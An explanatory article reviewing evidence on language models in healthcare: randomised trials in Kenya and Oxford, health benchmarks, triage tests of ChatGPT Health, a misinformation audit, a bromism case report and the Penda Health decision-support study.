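A hospital can also test whether using a model improves patients' health, without first working out each treatment's effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients with other clinicians' patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports such a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without help from a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

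Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no sign that the model was unsafe, but could not establish whether it helped. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. It would need even more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that planning, running and publishing a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

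## People asking chatbots about their symptoms

In the Kenyan trial, a clinician mediated between the language model and the patient. Someone who types symptoms into a chatbot at home decides alone what to mention, which suggestions to believe and whether to see a doctor. Even an accurate model is little help to a person who leaves out the important symptom or ignores the right suggestion.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through invented medical scenarios as if they were the patient. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four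 other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

Participants had to choose a course of action and name the relevant conditions. Three randomly chosen groups each used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

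The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with what appeared in the models' replies to participants.

| Model | Relevant condition named, full scenario | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation | Right course of action, full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

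The people using these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

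Better communication would not have prevented every error, because the models gave the wrong course of action 44% of the time even when tested alone. The participants were also not ill, and a frightened person might describe real symptoms more carefully or less carefully than they did. Newer models have replaced all three chatbots, but the trial's main finding is about how users and models interact, and that interaction does not automatically improve when a model has better medical knowledge.

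### Where the information went missing

Some participants never told the chatbot everything in their scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the first message described only part of the scenario. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

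Participants also missed correct suggestions in the chatbots' replies. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

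The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a chatbot told somebody in Britain to call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Two participants given the scenario about bleeding around the brain each told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly advised one to seek emergency care, but advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, but the symptoms both described were reason enough for urgent care because they can also be signs of meningitis.

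Even a perfectly calibrated model can give a misleading estimate when a message leaves out a detail. Suppose 1,000 people send the same message about a bad headache, and ten of them have bleeding around the brain. The headache came on suddenly for eight of those ten and for 50 of the other 990.

| What the model knows | People | With bleeding | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad headache | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
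| Bad headache, sudden onset | 58 | 8 | 14% |
| Bad headache, gradual onset | 942 | 2 | 0.2% |

A model that gives all 1,000 people a 1% chance is right on average, but the 58 with a sudden headache need a different answer. Identifying them requires asking how the headache began. Doctors routinely ask such questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and Bean and colleagues think chatbots for patients will need the same skill.

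### What health benchmarks measure

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions, but the trial found that these scores are a poor guide to how well the public does when using the model. Bean and colleagues collected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants using that model gave the right answer for the matching scenario.

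Simulated patients did not predict the human participants' results either. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the human participants did. It also did well on different scenarios than they did.

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, is closer to real use because it grades free-text replies in health conversations. Doctors write criteria for each conversation and assign points to them, and a language model checks which criteria a reply meets. The score is

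$$\frac{\text{points for the criteria that the reply meets}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}.$$

A doctor grading replies to a question about a three-week headache might give 5 points for asking how it began, 4 for listing the signs of an emergency and 3 for explaining that tumours are rare, and subtract 6 for claiming that nobody with a headache needs a doctor. A reply that meets only the first and third criteria scores 8 out of 12, or 67%. This score is a useful measure of how well the reply matches what doctors think a good one contains, but it doesn't depend on whether the person who received the reply ignored it, recovered or died.

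Criteria like these can still reveal problems that a check for false statements would miss. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 low-risk health questions, using wordings that varied in language, formality and use of medical terms. When a question was worded as someone with little medical knowledge might ask it, the answers left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. A language model did most of the grading, but two medically trained researchers checked the facts in 230 answers and found no errors.

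One would expect this pattern from a model that continues text as writers do, because writers often give simple answers to simple questions. Whatever the cause, the people who most need a full answer seem less likely to get one. Telling the models to keep the medical content the same for everyone reduced the loss of information for most of them, but the largest reductions were only about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen.

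### ChatGPT Health and four emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage, or judgment of how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) describes the 30 scenarios they wrote, each with and without findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, added obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance, and in half of the versions included a misleading remark, such as a friend's assurance that the symptoms were nothing serious. The test produced 960 replies.

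Three doctors set the correct answers using published guidelines. The possible answers were to stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. ChatGPT Health's advice was less urgent than the doctors' in 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (52%). For patients who could have stayed at home, it recommended seeing a doctor 65% of the time and never recommended the emergency department.

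The 52% figure comes from only two illnesses. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In a separate test of strokes, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 replies. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but does badly when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. One reply about asthma mentioned an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

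Misleading remarks mattered only in borderline cases, where they raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, and nearly all of the new recommendations were still acceptable. The results for suicidal patients are more worrying. When a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, all 16 replies included a banner with a crisis line, but none did when his message also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

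### Letters and prose

In the test, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, studied how much these constraints affect the result. They gave the same cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health itself. They presented the cases both in the original wording and as a patient might write them, and had the models answer with a letter or in prose. Two language models then converted each prose answer into a letter. The table covers the four emergency cases, which are the two illnesses, each with and without test results.

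| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Letter | 21% |
| Patient's own words | Prose | 50% |

When the question was in the patient's own words, every prose answer that was scored as not urgent enough told the patient to see a doctor the same day. Many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a home blood test was high. All of these answers, including the conditional ones, were scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department at all.

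Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that 52% is not the share of all emergencies that ChatGPT Health would miss, but their results don't show that its advice is safe. "Go to the emergency department if your reading is high" works only if the patient has a meter, uses it and acts on the result, and participants in the Oxford trial often failed to use good suggestions. The six models asked the patient a question in 37% of their prose responses. A better test would let the model ask its questions and give it prepared answers, which neither study did.

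A blinded comparison, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, used questions about breathing problems. The advice was not urgent enough in 4.7% of replies from ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% from Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases, which made up 50 of each model's replies, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also asked the chatbots how confident they were. They underestimated the urgency of 23 emergencies and reported high confidence each time. Their stated confidence did not help identify these errors, because they reported high confidence in 95.6% of all ratings. Every message in the test contained all the facts needed for the right answer, but real messages often leave some out.

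### Questions written to provoke mistakes

In an audit published in *BMJ Open*, experts rated half of chatbots' health answers problematic, and a fifth highly problematic. In February 2025, researchers asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They counted an answer as problematic if a person who followed it without professional advice could plausibly come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment. Two experts in each subject rated the answers, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026).

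The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives the example of asking how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The question falsely assumes that those benefits exist, and models often accept such premises. Open-ended questions like this produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. This may be partly because businesses such as stem-cell clinics write many of the web pages on those last three subjects.

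The researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how common bad answers are. Suppose one real question in 20 contains a trap like those in the audit, and chatbots give highly problematic answers to 20% of those questions and 1% of the rest. About 2% of all answers would then be highly problematic. Nobody has measured the real proportions, so the audit shows that chatbots can fail on such questions, but it doesn't show how often users get bad advice.

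The audit was also out of date when it appeared in April 2026. It tested Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*. ChatGPT 3.5 dates from 2022.

### The man who replaced his salt

In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was hallucinating and tried to escape from the hospital. He had bromism, a form of poisoning common in the early 20th century, when sedatives often contained bromide. The doctors, quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, reported that for three months he had replaced table salt, sodium chloride, with sodium bromide from the internet "after consultation with ChatGPT". He recovered,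 and the hospital discharged him after three weeks.

The man had read that bromide can replace chloride, though probably for other purposes, such as cleaning, according to Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* (2025). If ChatGPT did suggest the swap, the sentence may have been true in the chemistry texts it resembled and dangerous only as an answer about food. The doctors never saw the conversation, and The Jerusalem Post quotes them as saying they will never know exactly what ChatGPT replied. The man may have asked about chemistry without mentioning his diet, or ignored a warning.

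*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is good evidence that someone can come to serious harm after using a chatbot this way. It doesn't show how often that happens, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. Doctors also publish cases because they are unusual. Researchers could follow up on the case by asking current models for a substitute for chloride, with and without mentioning food, and counting how often the replies include bromide and a warning.

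According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI responded to a reporter's question about the case by pointing to its terms of service, which state that its products are not for diagnosing or treating any condition. Five months later, the company launched a product that, as Ramaswamy and colleagues describe it, advises people how urgently to see a clinician. They argue that such products may need safety checks before launch, as medical devices do.

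### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Some of the best evidence in favour of language models in medicine comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Several of the researchers work at Penda or OpenAI.

AI Consult avoids some of the problems in the Oxford trial because nobody has to ask it anything. Each time a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the model checks it. A green light means no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice. The clinician still makes every decision, but has to read the warning that a red light opens before continuing.

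Independent doctors reviewed the records for mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper reports one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits with the tool, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 13.9. That works out to a drop in diagnostic errors from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and in treatment errors from roughly 55% to 48%. Over the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were also learning to avoid mistakes.

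Some of the improvement could be in record-keeping rather than care. AI Consult warns clinicians when notes are incomplete, and the reviewing doctors could judge only what the notes contained. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but started recording the answers because of the tool would appear to make fewer errors.

Patients' own reports are less prone to this problem, but they showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not, a difference that chance could explain. The later randomised trial in Kenya did not settle the question either.

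Fewer errors may not visibly improve health, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. If the tool prevents a diagnostic error in 5.5% of visits, and one in 20 of those errors would have left the patient still unwell at the time of the follow-up call, the share of patients who are not better falls by less than 0.3 percentage points. A study would need to reach about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even the difference that Korom and colleagues observed. Follow-up calls would also miss some benefits. In one case, a red warning led a clinician to cancel an unnecessary antibiotic, and patients seldom feel any different for having avoided one.
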